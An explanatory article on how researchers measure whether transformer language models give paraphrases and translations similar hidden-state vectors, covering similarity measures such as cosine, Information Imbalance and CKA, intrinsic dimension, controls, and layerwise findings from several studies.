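# Paraphrase-invariant representations in transformer language models, and what probes on them can show

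## What does it mean for a hidden state to keep its meaning across paraphrases?

A transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models, turns text into vectors (long lists of numbers) and reworks them step by step until it can predict a word. At some of these steps, two sentences that say the same thing have similar vectors even though they share few words. A paraphrase-invariant representation is a vector, or part of one, that changes little when someone rewords a sentence but changes clearly when the meaning changes. Researchers look for such representations because they would show where in a network meaning affects the vectors more than wording does, and because a classifier that reads them might keep working when people phrase things in new ways.

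### Tokens, layers and sentence vectors

A model cuts a sentence into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention adds information from other tokens to each token's vector, and further arithmetic transforms the result. A hidden state is one token's vector after a given layer, so a sentence of five tokens has five hidden states per layer. GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers and 768 numbers in each hidden state. The 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state. To compare models of different sizes, researchers use relative depth, which is a layer's number divided by the total number of layers. Layer 6 of GPT-2 Small and layer 16 of this Llama 2 model both have a relative depth of 0.5.

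In most current language models, each hidden state depends only on its own token and the earlier ones. In "The dog bit the man", the vector for "dog" therefore contains nothing about the biting, and only the last token's vector can depend on the whole sentence. In BERT, an older Google model, every token's vector can depend on the whole sentence.

Comparing sentences requires one vector per sentence, called a sentence vector. There are three usual ways to make one at a chosen layer. The simplest is to use the hidden state of the last token. Another is to average the hidden states h₁ to h_T of the sentence's T tokens, which gives (h₁ + … + h_T) / T. The third is to concatenate the hidden states, which turns T vectors of d numbers into one vector of T × d numbers.

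These recipes keep different information, so how alike two sentences look depends partly on which one the researcher uses. Before the first layer, "The dog bit the man" and "The man bit the dog" have the same average because they consist of the same tokens. Their averages can differ only after attention has worked the word order into the hidden states. Concatenation keeps every token in its place but needs the same number of tokens from every sentence. *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations of text* (Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues, 2025) compared all three on DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, using English sentences and their Italian translations from novels. Each recipe matched the two languages best in the central layers. Using several tokens worked better than using the last one alone, and averaging worked best, probably because a translation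 seldom keeps its words in the same positions. But averaging has a drawback, shown on the same model in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026), where it raised the similarity between paraphrases but lowered the similarity between sentences that share only their grammar.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property of the text, such as its topic, from a model's hidden states, while the model stays unchanged. If the probe also succeeds on sentences outside its training data, the hidden states contain information about that property in a form the probe can use.

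### Two conditions

Dasgupta, Tanvir and Zhong (2026), in *Invariant Features in Language Models*, give a definition with two parts. Write Φ(x) for the sentence vector of x at some layer. Let x₁ and x₂ be paraphrases, and let x₃ mean something else. Then the representation is invariant if

- Φ(x₁) ≈ Φ(x₂): paraphrases lie close together;
- Φ(x₁) ≉ Φ(x₃): sentences with different meanings stay apart.

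The first condition, that paraphrases get the same vector, is useless without the second, that sentences with different meanings get different vectors. A model that maps every sentence to the same point, Φ(x) = c, satisfies the first condition perfectly, but no one could use its vectors to distinguish a sentence about a dog bite from a weather report.

Something close to this happens in practice. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compares the final internal states of Mamba, a non-transformer language model, for ten sentences on unrelated topics such as cats, quantum mechanics and pizza. The average pair had a cosine similarity of 0.9999, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way (the score is explained below). A test that used only paraphrases would have rated these states as highly invariant. Averages of the model's token outputs for the same sentences differed clearly, with a mean similarity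 of 0.453.

The second condition is just as easy to meet on its own. A system that assigned each distinct string a random point far from all the others would separate different meanings, but it would also separate every pair of paraphrases.

Neither ≈ nor ≉ has a fixed scale, so in practice researchers test whether x₁ is closer to x₂ than to x₃. The result depends heavily on the choice of x₃. If x₃ is a random sentence, counting shared words is often enough to pass the test, since paraphrases tend to share some words and random sentences hardly any, so a demanding test needs an x₃ that looks like x₁.

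### Four versions of one sentence

Take "The dog bit the man" as the starting point.

| Version | Sentence | What it shares with the original | Where an ideal representation puts it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase with few shared words | The hound sank its teeth into the fellow | The event, and only the word "the" | Close |
| Translation | El perro mordió al hombre | The event, and no words | Close |
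| Role swap | The man bit the dog | All the words and the grammar | Apart |
| Same grammar, unrelated content | The nurse closed the window | The grammar, and only the word "the" | Apart |

The first two rows test whether a representation stays similar when the wording changes. Lexical overlap, the share of words that two sentences have in common, is close to zero in the paraphrase and zero in the translation. Translations are useful for this test because shared words cannot easily explain a match between the vectors. However, names and punctuation often survive translation. In their 2025 comparison, Acevedo and colleagues dropped the last two tokens of every sentence because these were consistently punctuation marks and made the vectors similar for trivial reasons.

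The nurse sentence tests for the opposite error, a vector that reflects grammar rather than meaning. Acevedo and colleagues built roughly 2,000 such pairs, called syntax twins. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" has the same sequence of parts of speech as "A clever fox hid behind a bush". If the vectors represent meaning, those of syntax twins should be no more similar than those of any other two unrelated sentences.

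The role swap is the hardest of the four, since it has the same vocabulary and grammar as the original sentence. How far it should be from the original is debatable. Both sentences involve a dog, a man and a bite, so a sensible representation might place the swap nearer to the original than the sentence about the nurse and her window, but it should still place the swap farther away than any true paraphrase.

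In *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025), Denning, Guo and colleagues tested this ordering. They wrote 94 sentences like "the lawyer saved the author" and compared each with a passive paraphrase ("the author was saved by the lawyer") and with a role swap ("the author saved the lawyer"). In all four models (BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 and Persimmon), the vector for the role swap was closer to the original's than the vector for the passive was. It was also closer than the vector for a version with near-synonyms in the same roles, "the attorney rescued the writer". The 117 people whose ratings they analysed judged the passive much more similar in meaning to the original than the swap. These models are small by present standards, and the researchers chose versions trained on word prediction alone, so the result may not hold for larger ones. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of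 Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026), which measures agreement between different models, hints that the weakness is wider. In its results, the gap for event roles stays small at every depth, while the gap for logical scope is the largest.

### Paraphrase as a matter of degree

Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as units of language that carry the same meaning but can differ in words and structure, and shows that the boundary is often unclear. "I am going" and "I go" are interchangeable in many contexts, but a past and a future tense usually are not. "My chihuahua is sick" and "My dog is sick" convey the same thing if the speaker has one dog, but "chihuahua" and "dog" are not always interchangeable, since someone who dislikes chihuahuas may love dogs. "Can you pass the salt?" is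 a question in form but works as a request at the table. Wahle criticizes most systems for giving each pair a single binary label, which does not show which change preserved or broke the meaning.

The hound sentence in the table has the same problem. "Sank its teeth into" suggests a deeper bite than "bit", and "fellow" adds a tone that "man" lacks. Research datasets contain such shifts too. For example, Acevedo and colleagues pair "We must carefully observe the rules" with "The rules must be followed with care", which drops the "we". The Spanish translation in the same dataset, "Debemos observar cuidadosamente las reglas", keeps it in the verb ending, and so is arguably the closer match. Acevedo and colleagues describe their paraphrases as only approximately the same in meaning.

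Whoever builds a paraphrase dataset has to decide which changes preserve a sentence's meaning, and different decisions define different invariances. *Invariant Atoms* (2026) uses 64,093 sentences grouped around 1,400 starting sentences. Its meaning-preserving changes include formal, casual, simplified and passive versions, as well as questions and imperatives. Its meaning-changing set covers changes of entity, attribute, relation, negation, quantity, time and intent. Under this scheme, "Did the dog bite the man?" can count as a rewording of "The dog bit the man", although one asks and the other asserts. That is reasonable for studying propositional content, but it would be the wrong choice for studying whether a speaker is claiming something.

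Paraphrases can differ in emphasis, tone or implication, so a perfect representation would not give all of them identical vectors. When the vectors of two paraphrases are a short distance apart, the distance may reflect one of these differences or only a difference in wording, and we cannot tell which from the vectors alone.

### Cosine similarity and crowded vectors

"Close" also needs a measure, and the usual one is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

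cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. It does not depend on the vectors' lengths.

Whether a cosine of 0.9 between two sentence vectors indicates strong agreement depends on how the model's other vectors are distributed. Suppose every sentence vector is the sum of a part of length 3 that all sentences share and a perpendicular part of length 1 that is specific to the sentence. Two unrelated sentences whose specific parts are perpendicular to each other then have a cosine of 9/10 = 0.9. If the specific parts of two paraphrases have a cosine of 0.5, their full vectors have a cosine of 9.5/10 = 0.95. The shared part has reduced the difference between the unrelated pair and the paraphrases from 0.5 to 0.05.

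This crowding is called anisotropy. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) found it in BERT, GPT-2 and the older model ELMo. In almost every layer of all three models, the word vectors occupy a narrow cone. In GPT-2, the cosine similarity between the vectors of two randomly chosen words averaged roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and nearly 1 in the last layer.

One remedy is to measure the crowding and take it out. Park, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Code-Switching Reveals Language Anchoring in Multilingual LLMs*, compute the average cosine μ between random, unrelated questions at each layer and replace the raw cosine s by

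(s − μ) / (1 − μ)

In the example above, μ is 0.9 and the paraphrases score (0.95 − 0.9) / 0.1 = 0.5, which is exactly the cosine of their own parts. Real vectors do not split so neatly. Park and colleagues also point out that the correction magnifies tiny differences when μ is close to 1, because it divides by 1 − μ. When μ is 0.99, it magnifies them a hundredfold.

The problem is worse in some models than in others. Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, tested nineteen ways of comparing vectors on nineteen models and seven datasets. For the ten models with well-spread vectors, the best alternative beat cosine by a negligible 0.001 in rank correlation with the datasets' labels. For the nine crowded models, the margin was 0.055. When Parupudi removed the few dominant directions from the crowded models' vectors, cosine recovered most of the loss.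 This supports crowding as the cause, although the removal also discards whatever else those directions hold. Research on paraphrase invariance mostly studies plain language models, and nearly all of those in the set were crowded. A raw cosine from a crowded model means little without the scores of unrelated sentences at the same layer for comparison. Some researchers avoid the raw value and look only at which sentences are each other's nearest neighbours, which is the idea behind rank-based measures.

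Crowding does not easily explain the role-swap result. Denning and colleagues rescaled each number in the hidden state by its average and spread over a large collection of sentences before computing cosines, and the swapped sentences were still closer to the originals than the passives were.

### Three different claims

The statement that a model "represents meaning independently of wording" can stand for any of three claims, and they need different evidence.

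Keeping its meaning across paraphrases can mean that the vectors for whole sentences are close in overall distance, to which every direction in the vector contributes. The comparisons by Denning and colleagues test this directly.

*Some directions within the vectors are stable.* Most of the vector may change with the wording, as long as its values along certain directions stay nearly the same under rewording and change when the meaning does. Dasgupta and colleagues call these invariant directions, and a set of them spans an invariant subspace. Suppose a passive rewording moves a sentence vector 10 units along directions that record grammar and 0.1 along one that records who did the biting, while a role swap moves it 1 unit and 3 units respectively. The swap is closer to the original in overall distance, at about 3.2 units against 10, but the second direction still separates the two cases.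 Stable directions can therefore exist even when overall distance fails to identify paraphrases. Conversely, if paraphrases are closer on average in squared distance than sentences with other meanings, the same must be true along at least one direction, because squared distance is a sum over perpendicular directions.

A classifier can read the meaning from hidden states even if paraphrases have neither close vectors nor a stable direction. Suppose a hidden state has one number for whether "dog" comes before "man" and another for whether the sentence is passive. Turning active into passive flips both numbers, so no single direction represents who bit whom in both voices. A classifier that can combine the two numbers can still identify who bit whom. Denning and colleagues anticipated a similar shortcut, based on noun order and the presence of "by", and used twelve sentence structures in a second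 experiment to block it. Linear classifiers, which can only weigh and add the numbers, mostly had an accuracy below 0.6 at telling shared from reversed roles, where guessing gives 0.5. The same kind of classifier reached 0.79 on the attention weights of one component of BERT, so the network contained the information even where the classifiers could recover little of it from the hidden states.

Probe results also depend on whether the model processes the two sentences separately or together. *Computation Over Geometry* (Deng, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, uses sentence pairs that share nearly all their words but are only sometimes paraphrases. It scores each method by AUC, the probability that the method ranks a random paraphrase pair above a random non-paraphrase pair, with 0.5 as chance. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the cosine between two separately computed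 sentence vectors scored 0.556, and a linear probe given both vectors scored 0.483. When the model processed both sentences in one context, a linear probe on the last token scored 0.941. A high score from this last kind of probe is evidence that the model can compare two sentences in the same context. It does not support the claim that paraphrases have similar vectors, which barely held in this test.

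## How do researchers find the layers where paraphrases come together?

Researchers collect pairs of sentences with the same meaning and run the model on each sentence separately. At every layer, they turn each sentence's hidden states into a single vector, measure how well the originals' vectors match the paraphrases' vectors, and plot the score against relative depth. They then repeat the measurement on material where the match should disappear, such as randomly paired sentences. The curve depends heavily on the choice of sentences and similarity measure.

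### Building the matched sentences

For their 2026 paper on syntax and meaning, Acevedo and colleagues had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro propose 250 sequences of parts of speech, each six to ten words long, and write up to 100 sentences for each. They dropped sequences that produced unnatural sentences or fewer than five sentences, leaving 2,098 sentences in 96 sequences.

ChatGPT then wrote a loose paraphrase of each sentence, with instructions to change its structure in varied ways, such as using synonyms or switching between active and passive voice. Language models also translated the sentences into Arabic, Chinese, German, Italian, Spanish and Turkish. For each language, a native or advanced speaker checked at least 50 random translations, and the team repeated the process until the whole sample was acceptable. Finally, each sentence was paired with a syntax twin, a sentence with the same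 grammar but an unrelated meaning.

Acevedo and colleagues discarded any paraphrase whose word overlap with the original was 0.65 or more, which left roughly 2,000 pairs. This limit is loose enough to allow "We must carefully observe the rules" and "The rules must be followed with care", which share "must", "the" and "rules", half the words of the original. The syntax twins have an average overlap of only 0.1, so paraphrases and twins differ in how many words they share with the original as well as in meaning.

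Sentences that a language model writes on request are probably more uniform than natural ones, and these have at most ten words each. For their 2025 comparison of translations, Acevedo and colleagues took sentence pairs from novels, each 40 to 80 tokens long, in English and one of six other European languages. They used between 1,000 and 3,000 pairs per language. These pairs are closer to ordinary text, but they include no syntax twins or English paraphrases.

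### From sentences to distances

Researchers next turn each sentence into one vector per layer. Acevedo and colleagues averaged or concatenated the last three hidden states of every sentence, because the shortest sentences in the 2026 paraphrase and translation data have three tokens. These hidden states can also reflect the earlier words. The researchers got essentially the same results when they repeated the experiments with six tokens on the sentences that were long enough.

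A few numbers in a hidden state can be so large that they dominate any distance. To limit their effect, the researchers capped all values at the 5th and 95th percentiles. They then scaled each vector to length 1 and computed the distance between each pair of sentences in the same set. The squared distance between two such vectors is 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so sorting sentences by distance gives the same order as sorting by cosine similarity.

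### Information Imbalance

Both papers compare the two sets with Information Imbalance, which *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (2021) introduced as a way to compare any two measures of distance between the same items. Suppose space X holds the vectors of the original sentences at some layer, and space Y holds those of the paraphrases at the same layer. Take sentence 17 and find its nearest neighbour among the originals, say sentence 402. Then sort the paraphrases by their distance from paraphrase 17 and note where paraphrase 402 comes. If it comes first, the closest neighbour is the same in both spaces. If it comes 900th, X was no guide to Y for this sentence. Information Imbalance averages this rank over all N sentences and rescales it:

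Δ(X→Y) = 2/(N − 1) × (average rank in Y of each point's nearest neighbour in X)

With N = 1,001, every sentence has 1,000 possible neighbours, and the average rank is multiplied by 0.002. An average rank of 1, the best possible, gives 0.002, and an average rank of 50 gives 0.1. If the two spaces are unrelated, the ranks are spread evenly from 1 to 1,000, so their average is 500.5 and the result is about 1.

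Scores from small samples are misleading. With five sentences the factor is 0.5, so even a perfect match scores 0.5, and a chance-level match scores 1.25. Someone used to scores from large samples would mistake the perfect match for a mediocre one.

Information Imbalance compares the arrangement of the originals with the arrangement of the paraphrases, without using the distance between a sentence and its own paraphrase. If rewording rotated every vector in the same way, each paraphrase could end up far from its original and the score would still be perfect. A low value therefore doesn't show that paraphrases lie close together, which is the first condition of invariance. It does guard against collapse, because when all vectors are the same, the nearest neighbour is arbitrary and the score is no better than chance.

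The direction of the comparison also matters. If y = x², we can calculate y from x, but we can't tell from y whether x was positive or negative. Both x = 2 and x = −2 give y = 4, so points that are neighbours in y can be far apart in x. In 2025, Acevedo and colleagues used artificial data to test whether Information Imbalance detects this asymmetry. They drew 2,500 random vectors X of ten numbers from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and computed Y from each by applying a linear map and adding noise. They varied how many independent directions the map preserved, from one to all ten. Information Imbalance was clearly lower from X to Y than from Y to X, as it should be, because Y is a degraded copy of X. Measures that give one value for both directions could track how much information X and Y shared, but not which of them contained more.

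When only overall agreement matters, one number is easier to plot. In their 2026 paper, Acevedo and colleagues average the two directions and subtract the result from 1:

Similarity = 1 − [Δ(X→Y) + Δ(Y→X)] / 2

This score is about 0 for unrelated sets and about 1 when all nearest neighbours coincide. (The paper divides by N instead of N − 1, which makes no practical difference with 2,000 sentences.) Even a similarity of 0.7 corresponds to an average rank of about 300 out of 2,000. A similarity of 0.5 could mean that every nearest neighbour ranks around 500th in the other set, or that the layer matches half the sentences perfectly and the other half at random.

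### Other measures of similarity

Three other measures are common. The table gives their values for 1,001 sentence pairs.

| Measure | What it compares | Perfect match | Unrelated sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information Imbalance | The rank in one set of nearest neighbours from the other | 0.002 | About 1 |
| Neighbourhood overlap, k = 10 | The ten nearest neighbours of each sentence in the two sets | 1 | 0.01 |
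| Centred kernel alignment | All pairwise dot products within each set | 1 | Depends on the length of the vectors, and can approach 1 |
| Recall at 3 | Each original with every paraphrase | 1 | 0.003 |

Neighbourhood overlap is the share of a sentence's k nearest neighbours that are the same in both sets. Like Information Imbalance, it needs only the distances between points, and the Python package *DADApy* includes both measures. Its weakness is the sharp cut-off at k. With k = 10, a neighbour that moves from 10th to 11th place counts as lost. In the 2025 comparison of English with Italian, neighbourhood overlap never rose above roughly 0.4, and with last-token vectors it reached only about 0.1. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that it underestimates the agreement.

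Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, uses every pair of sentences instead of only the closest. It first subtracts each set's average vector. Then it makes a table K of the dot products between all originals and a table L of the dot products between all paraphrases, and computes the cosine between the two tables as if each were one long vector:

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / (√Σ Kᵢⱼ² × √Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

CKA can be misleadingly high when vectors are long. Acevedo and colleagues compared random vectors of 100,000 numbers with shortened copies that kept only some of the numbers. CKA was close to 1 even when the copy kept a small fraction, while Information Imbalance and neighbourhood overlap still differed between small fractions and larger ones. Vector length seems to have inflated CKA for real sentences too. When they concatenated 20 hidden states per sentence, CKA indicated that English and Italian were very similar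 in the first layers of DeepSeek-V3, but the other two measures showed little similarity.

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*. They compared layers within and between models using last-token vectors. Of the alternatives they tried, including neighbourhood overlap, only CKA gave interpretable results that broadly agreed with Information Imbalance. The English–Italian comparison is therefore reassuring, because all three measures reached their best values in the same central layers for every type of sentence vector.

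Paraphrase retrieval is the most direct test, because it compares sentences with their own paraphrases. For each original sentence, Acevedo and colleagues ranked every paraphrase in the dataset by cosine similarity and measured how often the right one was in the top three (recall at 3). At the best layer, recall was 0.85 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.91 for the much smaller Qwen2-7b and 0.55 for Gemma3-12b. Guessing would score about 0.002.

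These results are strong, but the task is easier than it sounds because the wrong candidates are mostly unrelated sentences, so shared words may again be enough to identify the right one. The dataset has no role-swapped versions of the originals, which would be much harder to rule out. Recall also falls as the pool of candidates grows, so values from datasets of different sizes are not comparable. Before comparing the two groups, the researchers subtracted the average representation of the originals from each original and the average representation of the paraphrases from each paraphrase, which removes any constant offset between the groups.

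### Scores that rise with the size of the model

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) explains why CKA behaves this way. The hypothesis is that the representations in different neural networks become more alike as the networks grow. Gröger and colleagues argue that part of the evidence for it is an artifact of the similarity measures, for two reasons that also matter for comparing layers.

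One is width, the number of values d in each vector. The dot product of two long random vectors is rarely exactly zero, and CKA adds up the squares of many such accidental matches. Its baseline for unrelated data therefore grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where n is the number of sentences, as long as d is small compared with n. For pure noise that varies equally in all directions, the baseline is about d/(n + d). A hidden state of DeepSeek-V3 has 7,168 values, so with 2,000 sentences this baseline would be 0.78, or 0.99 if 20 hidden states were concatenated. Real hidden states vary mostly along a smaller number of directions, which lowers the baseline a great deal. In the English–Italian comparison, CKA for last-token vectors in the final layer was only 0.059. But concatenation could still produce a high score for unrelated representations.

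Neighbourhood overlap largely avoids this problem. Gröger and colleagues prove that its baseline for independent data is k/(n − 1), regardless of width. The baseline for Information Imbalance doesn't depend on width either, because the average rank between unrelated sets depends only on the number of sentences.

Researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Even if no layers are related, some pair will score above average by chance, and the best score tends to rise with the number of pairs. Two 32-layer models have 1,024 pairs. The expected inflation is at most proportional to σ√(log M), where σ is the size of the random fluctuations and M is the number of comparisons. This bound grows slowly with M, so σ usually matters more. If the ranks of different sentences were independent, the chance fluctuations of Information Imbalance would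 be around 0.01 with 2,000 sentences and 0.08 with 50. Picking the best of 60 layers therefore has little effect in the 2026 dataset but could create a spurious peak in a small one.

Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by shuffling. They keep one set in order, randomly reorder the other, recompute the score, and repeat this K times. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as the real one) / (K + 1)

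so 199 shuffles can give a p-value as low as 0.005. If the reported result is the best layer, each shuffle must also go through all the layers and keep its own best score. Otherwise the test compares a selected maximum with unselected values. The authors also rescale the scores so that anything below a threshold set by the shuffles counts as zero and a perfect match still counts as 1. After this correction, most of the apparent convergence between models in measures like CKA disappeared, while the agreement about nearest neighbours remained significant.

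### Intrinsic dimension

The methods so far all require matched sentences, but intrinsic dimension can suggest which layers to examine using ordinary text alone. The intrinsic dimension of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions needed to describe it locally. For example, a point on a crumpled sheet of paper has three coordinates in the room, but two are enough to locate it on the sheet, so the sheet's intrinsic dimension is 2. Cheng and colleagues studied five models with hidden states of 4,096 numbers each and found intrinsic dimensions on the order of ten.

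The estimate comes from how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. In d dimensions, the number of points within a radius r grows like r^d. To take in twice as many neighbours, the radius must grow by a factor of 2^(1/d). This factor is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a surface and only 1.07 in ten dimensions. GRIDE, the estimator that Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2022), in *The generalized ratios intrinsic dimension estimator*, developed, uses this relation. For each point i, it takes the distance to the 2k-th nearest neighbour and divides it by the distance to the k-th:

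μᵢ = r(i, 2k) / r(i, k)

If the points are evenly spread in the neighbourhood, half of these ratios should be below 2^(1/d). GRIDE uses all the ratios to find the d that makes them most likely. With k = 1, it reduces to TwoNN, an older method from *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017). TwoNN needs only the first two neighbours and estimates d as n / Σ log μᵢ.

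The choice of k matters because the dimension can look different at different distances. Up close, a sheet of paper is a three-dimensional tangle of fibres, and noise in the vectors similarly inflates the estimate at short distances. Larger values of k reduce the effect of noise, but the neighbourhood may then be curved or unevenly filled, which violates the assumption behind the formula. *Scale adaptive and robust intrinsic dimension estimation via optimal neighbourhood identification* (2024) describes this as a trade-off between robustness to noise and even density. Cheng and colleagues plotted the estimate against k and picked, by eye, a value where the curve was flat. For normal text they chose values between 16 and 128, and halving or doubling k changed the results very little.

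Researchers in one study sampled 50,000 passages of 20 words from each of three collections of text, with no paraphrases among them, and estimated the dimension of the last-token vectors at every layer. In all five models they tested, the dimension peaked before the final layers. Probes for grammar and meaning first came close to their best accuracy at about the same depth, so the peak is a natural place to look for paraphrase-invariant representations.

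But a high intrinsic dimension means only that the vectors vary in many independent ways, and some of that variation could come from differences in wording. Cheng and colleagues also report conflicting evidence from earlier research, mainly on vision and protein models, which found the crucial semantic information where the dimension falls. They suggest that the methods may explain part of the disagreement, since the earlier work averaged over tokens and tested for meaning with a nearest-neighbour classifier. Until someone settles this, the dimension curve can narrow down the candidate layers, but only a comparison of matched sentences can show whether paraphrases come together there.

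### Controls

The simplest control is to shuffle the pairs. When Acevedo and colleagues matched each original sentence with the paraphrase or twin of a random sentence, the similarity fell to about 0 at every layer. In the 2025 comparison, shuffled Spanish translations likewise gave an Information Imbalance close to 1 throughout DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1-8b. This rules out the general shape of the vector cloud, such as the crowding that inflates cosine similarity, as the source of the scores. But shuffling removes everything the paired sentences had in common, including shared words, topic and length, so a score that disappears under shuffling could have come from any of these.

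Shared grammar is one such alternative, and researchers test it with syntax twins, which have the same grammar as the original sentences but unrelated meanings. The twins score well above chance on the neighbourhood measure at every depth, so a score above chance isn't enough to show that a model represents shared meaning. The originals and their twins fall into the same 96 grammatical groups. If a model places sentences with the same grammar near each other, the two sets will have similar neighbourhoods.

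The same effect could also raise the scores of paraphrases. ChatGPT had instructions to change the structure, but it may have changed all sentences of one type in the same way, for instance by making them passive. The paraphrases would then form groups that mirror those of the originals. This is unlikely to explain most of the match, for two reasons. Paraphrases score low in the earliest layers, where twins already score high. And matching sentences by grammatical group alone would give a recall at 3 below 0.2, while DeepSeek-V3 achieved 0.85.

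Shared vocabulary is harder to exclude. The ideal control would be a set of sentences that share as many words with the originals as the paraphrases do, but mean something else. Neither paper by Acevedo and colleagues includes one. The filter at 0.65 removes only the most similar wordings, and the twins share too few words with the originals to serve as a comparison. Translations partly fill this gap. In the 2026 data, their similarity to the English originals follows nearly the same curve as that of the English paraphrases, and is slightly higher. If shared words were the main cause, the paraphrases should have been more similar to the originals than the translations were, especially those in Arabic and Chinese. This is good evidence that the similarity depends on more than shared vocabulary. It does not show that the vectors distinguish sentences that use the same words to say different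 things, and the models that Denning and colleagues tested did badly at this.

To test whether a pattern depends on the model processing real language, Cheng and colleagues shuffled all the words in each text collection and cut the result into new passages. The middle layers then had a much lower intrinsic dimension than with normal text. But the shuffling also left the passages without a consistent topic, so this test does not separate the effect of word order from that of topic. Shuffling the words within each passage would have kept the topic and removed only the order.

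The other control is an untrained model, which has the same architecture but random weights. It is useful because averaging the vectors of shared words can make two sentences look alike even if the network has learned nothing. Cheng and colleagues used saved versions of Pythia from different stages of training and found that the peak in intrinsic dimension was absent at the start and grew during training. Acevedo and colleagues also used such versions, but only to measure how much of each sentence vector their estimates of grammar and meaning account for. They did not plot paraphrase similarity for an untrained model, so it is unclear how much of their similarity curve comes from training and how much from shared words passing through the architecture.

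## Which layers respond to meaning more than to wording?

In most of the language models tested, sentences with the same meaning match best around the middle of the network. The match is poor in the first layers and weakens again at the output. Sentences with the same grammar match at every depth. The position of the best layers also varies between models, which matters when choosing a single layer to work with.

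### Translations from novels

In a 2025 comparison by Acevedo and colleagues, the longest sentences came from novels and their translations. In DeepSeek-V3, the Information Imbalance from English to Italian was high in the first layers, meaning that the representations matched poorly. It was lowest at a relative depth of about 0.6 and stayed low until roughly 0.9. The two languages matched less well in the last layer than in the middle of the network, but better than in the first layer. The researchers' explanation is that the last layers have to produce a next word in a particular language and still need some of the meaning to choose it.

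The match also holds between different models. In one test, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 processed the English sentences and DeepSeek-V3 processed the Hungarian translations. A central layer of Llama 3 agreed best with DeepSeek-V3 layers at relative depths between about 0.45 and 0.8. Since the two models have different weights, the quirks of a single network cannot explain this agreement.

### Why several tokens work better than one

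In the English–Italian comparison, neighbourhood overlap at the best layer was about 0.1 for the last token, 0.2 for 20 concatenated tokens and 0.4 for averaged tokens. In the deeper layers, averaging more tokens always increased the overlap, but concatenating more did not bring the same steady gain.

Acevedo and colleagues also measured how well the last token's neighbourhoods predict those of an earlier token in the same sentences. In the first layers of DeepSeek-V3, the last token gave no information about a token five places back. In deeper layers, the tokens predicted each other better, especially at relative depths between 0.6 and 0.9, where translations also match well. If many tokens hold overlapping information about the sentence, averaging them strengthens what they share and weakens what is specific to each. The overlap was stronger in DeepSeek-V3 than in Llama 3, and stronger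 in English than in Italian.

Averaging also improved the match between languages in the early layers, but probably for a different reason. Two languages can match there because they share tokens such as names, or because the model stores a word and its translation as similar vectors. We can learn about single words from a better match in these layers, but very little about whole sentences.

### Languages and model size

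Spanish, Dutch, German and French gave nearly the same curve as Italian. Hungarian's curve had the same shape, but the match was weaker. Hungarian is the only one of the six languages outside the Indo-European family and also has the least text online, so either could be the reason.

Acevedo and colleagues ran the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on English and twelve other languages, with 1,000 sentence pairs for each. All twelve had a similar profile. Languages with a larger share of the world's websites had a lower minimum imbalance with English. The correlation was −0.86 without Chinese, the one language that did not fit the pattern. Including Chinese reduces it to −0.56, which is no longer significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.06). Excluding Chinese is defensible, because the researchers believe their source underestimates the amount of Chinese online and Qwen's developer is Chinese. But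 only three of the remaining languages (Hungarian, Turkish and Finnish) are not Indo-European, and these tended to match English less well. The data therefore cannot separate the effect of the amount of training text from that of a language's distance from English.

In the last quarter of DeepSeek-V3's layers, the neighbours of an English sentence predict the neighbours of its translation better than the reverse. Near the middle, where the match is closest, both directions work equally well, as one would expect if these layers represent content mostly independently of language. In the first layers, the other language predicts English better, possibly because of how the model splits text into tokens. The pattern is much the same for Italian, French, Spanish, German and Hungarian. In Llama 3, English loses its advantage at the last layer.

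In a comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3 models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, the larger models matched English and Italian better, mainly in the inner layers, and their best layer was slightly closer to the input. The comparison among the three Llama models is better evidence for an effect of size, because DeepSeek-V3 also differs from them in architecture and training data.

### Paraphrases and syntax twins

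In a 2026 paper, Acevedo and colleagues repeat the measurement within English. In DeepSeek-V3, the similarity between sentences and their paraphrases is low in the early layers, high in the middle layers, and clearly drops only at the very last layer. They suggest that the early layers mostly reflect the sentences' different words and structures, which the network then combines into a meaning that both versions share.

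The curve for syntax twins is much flatter. With the last six tokens concatenated, similarity stays above 0.7 at every layer of DeepSeek-V3. With averaged tokens, it is lower but still above 0.4 throughout. Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b gave very similar results for the twins.

The heights of the paraphrase and twin curves are not comparable, because the grammatical groups in the data raise the twins' scores. Each group has about 22 original sentences. If a sentence's nearest neighbour always came from its own group, and the group's twins also lay together, the neighbour's average rank among the twins would be about 11, which gives a similarity of about 0.99. Grouping probably contributes much less to the paraphrases' scores. The curves can show where each kind of match rises and falls, but they cannot show that meaning outweighs grammar at a given layer.

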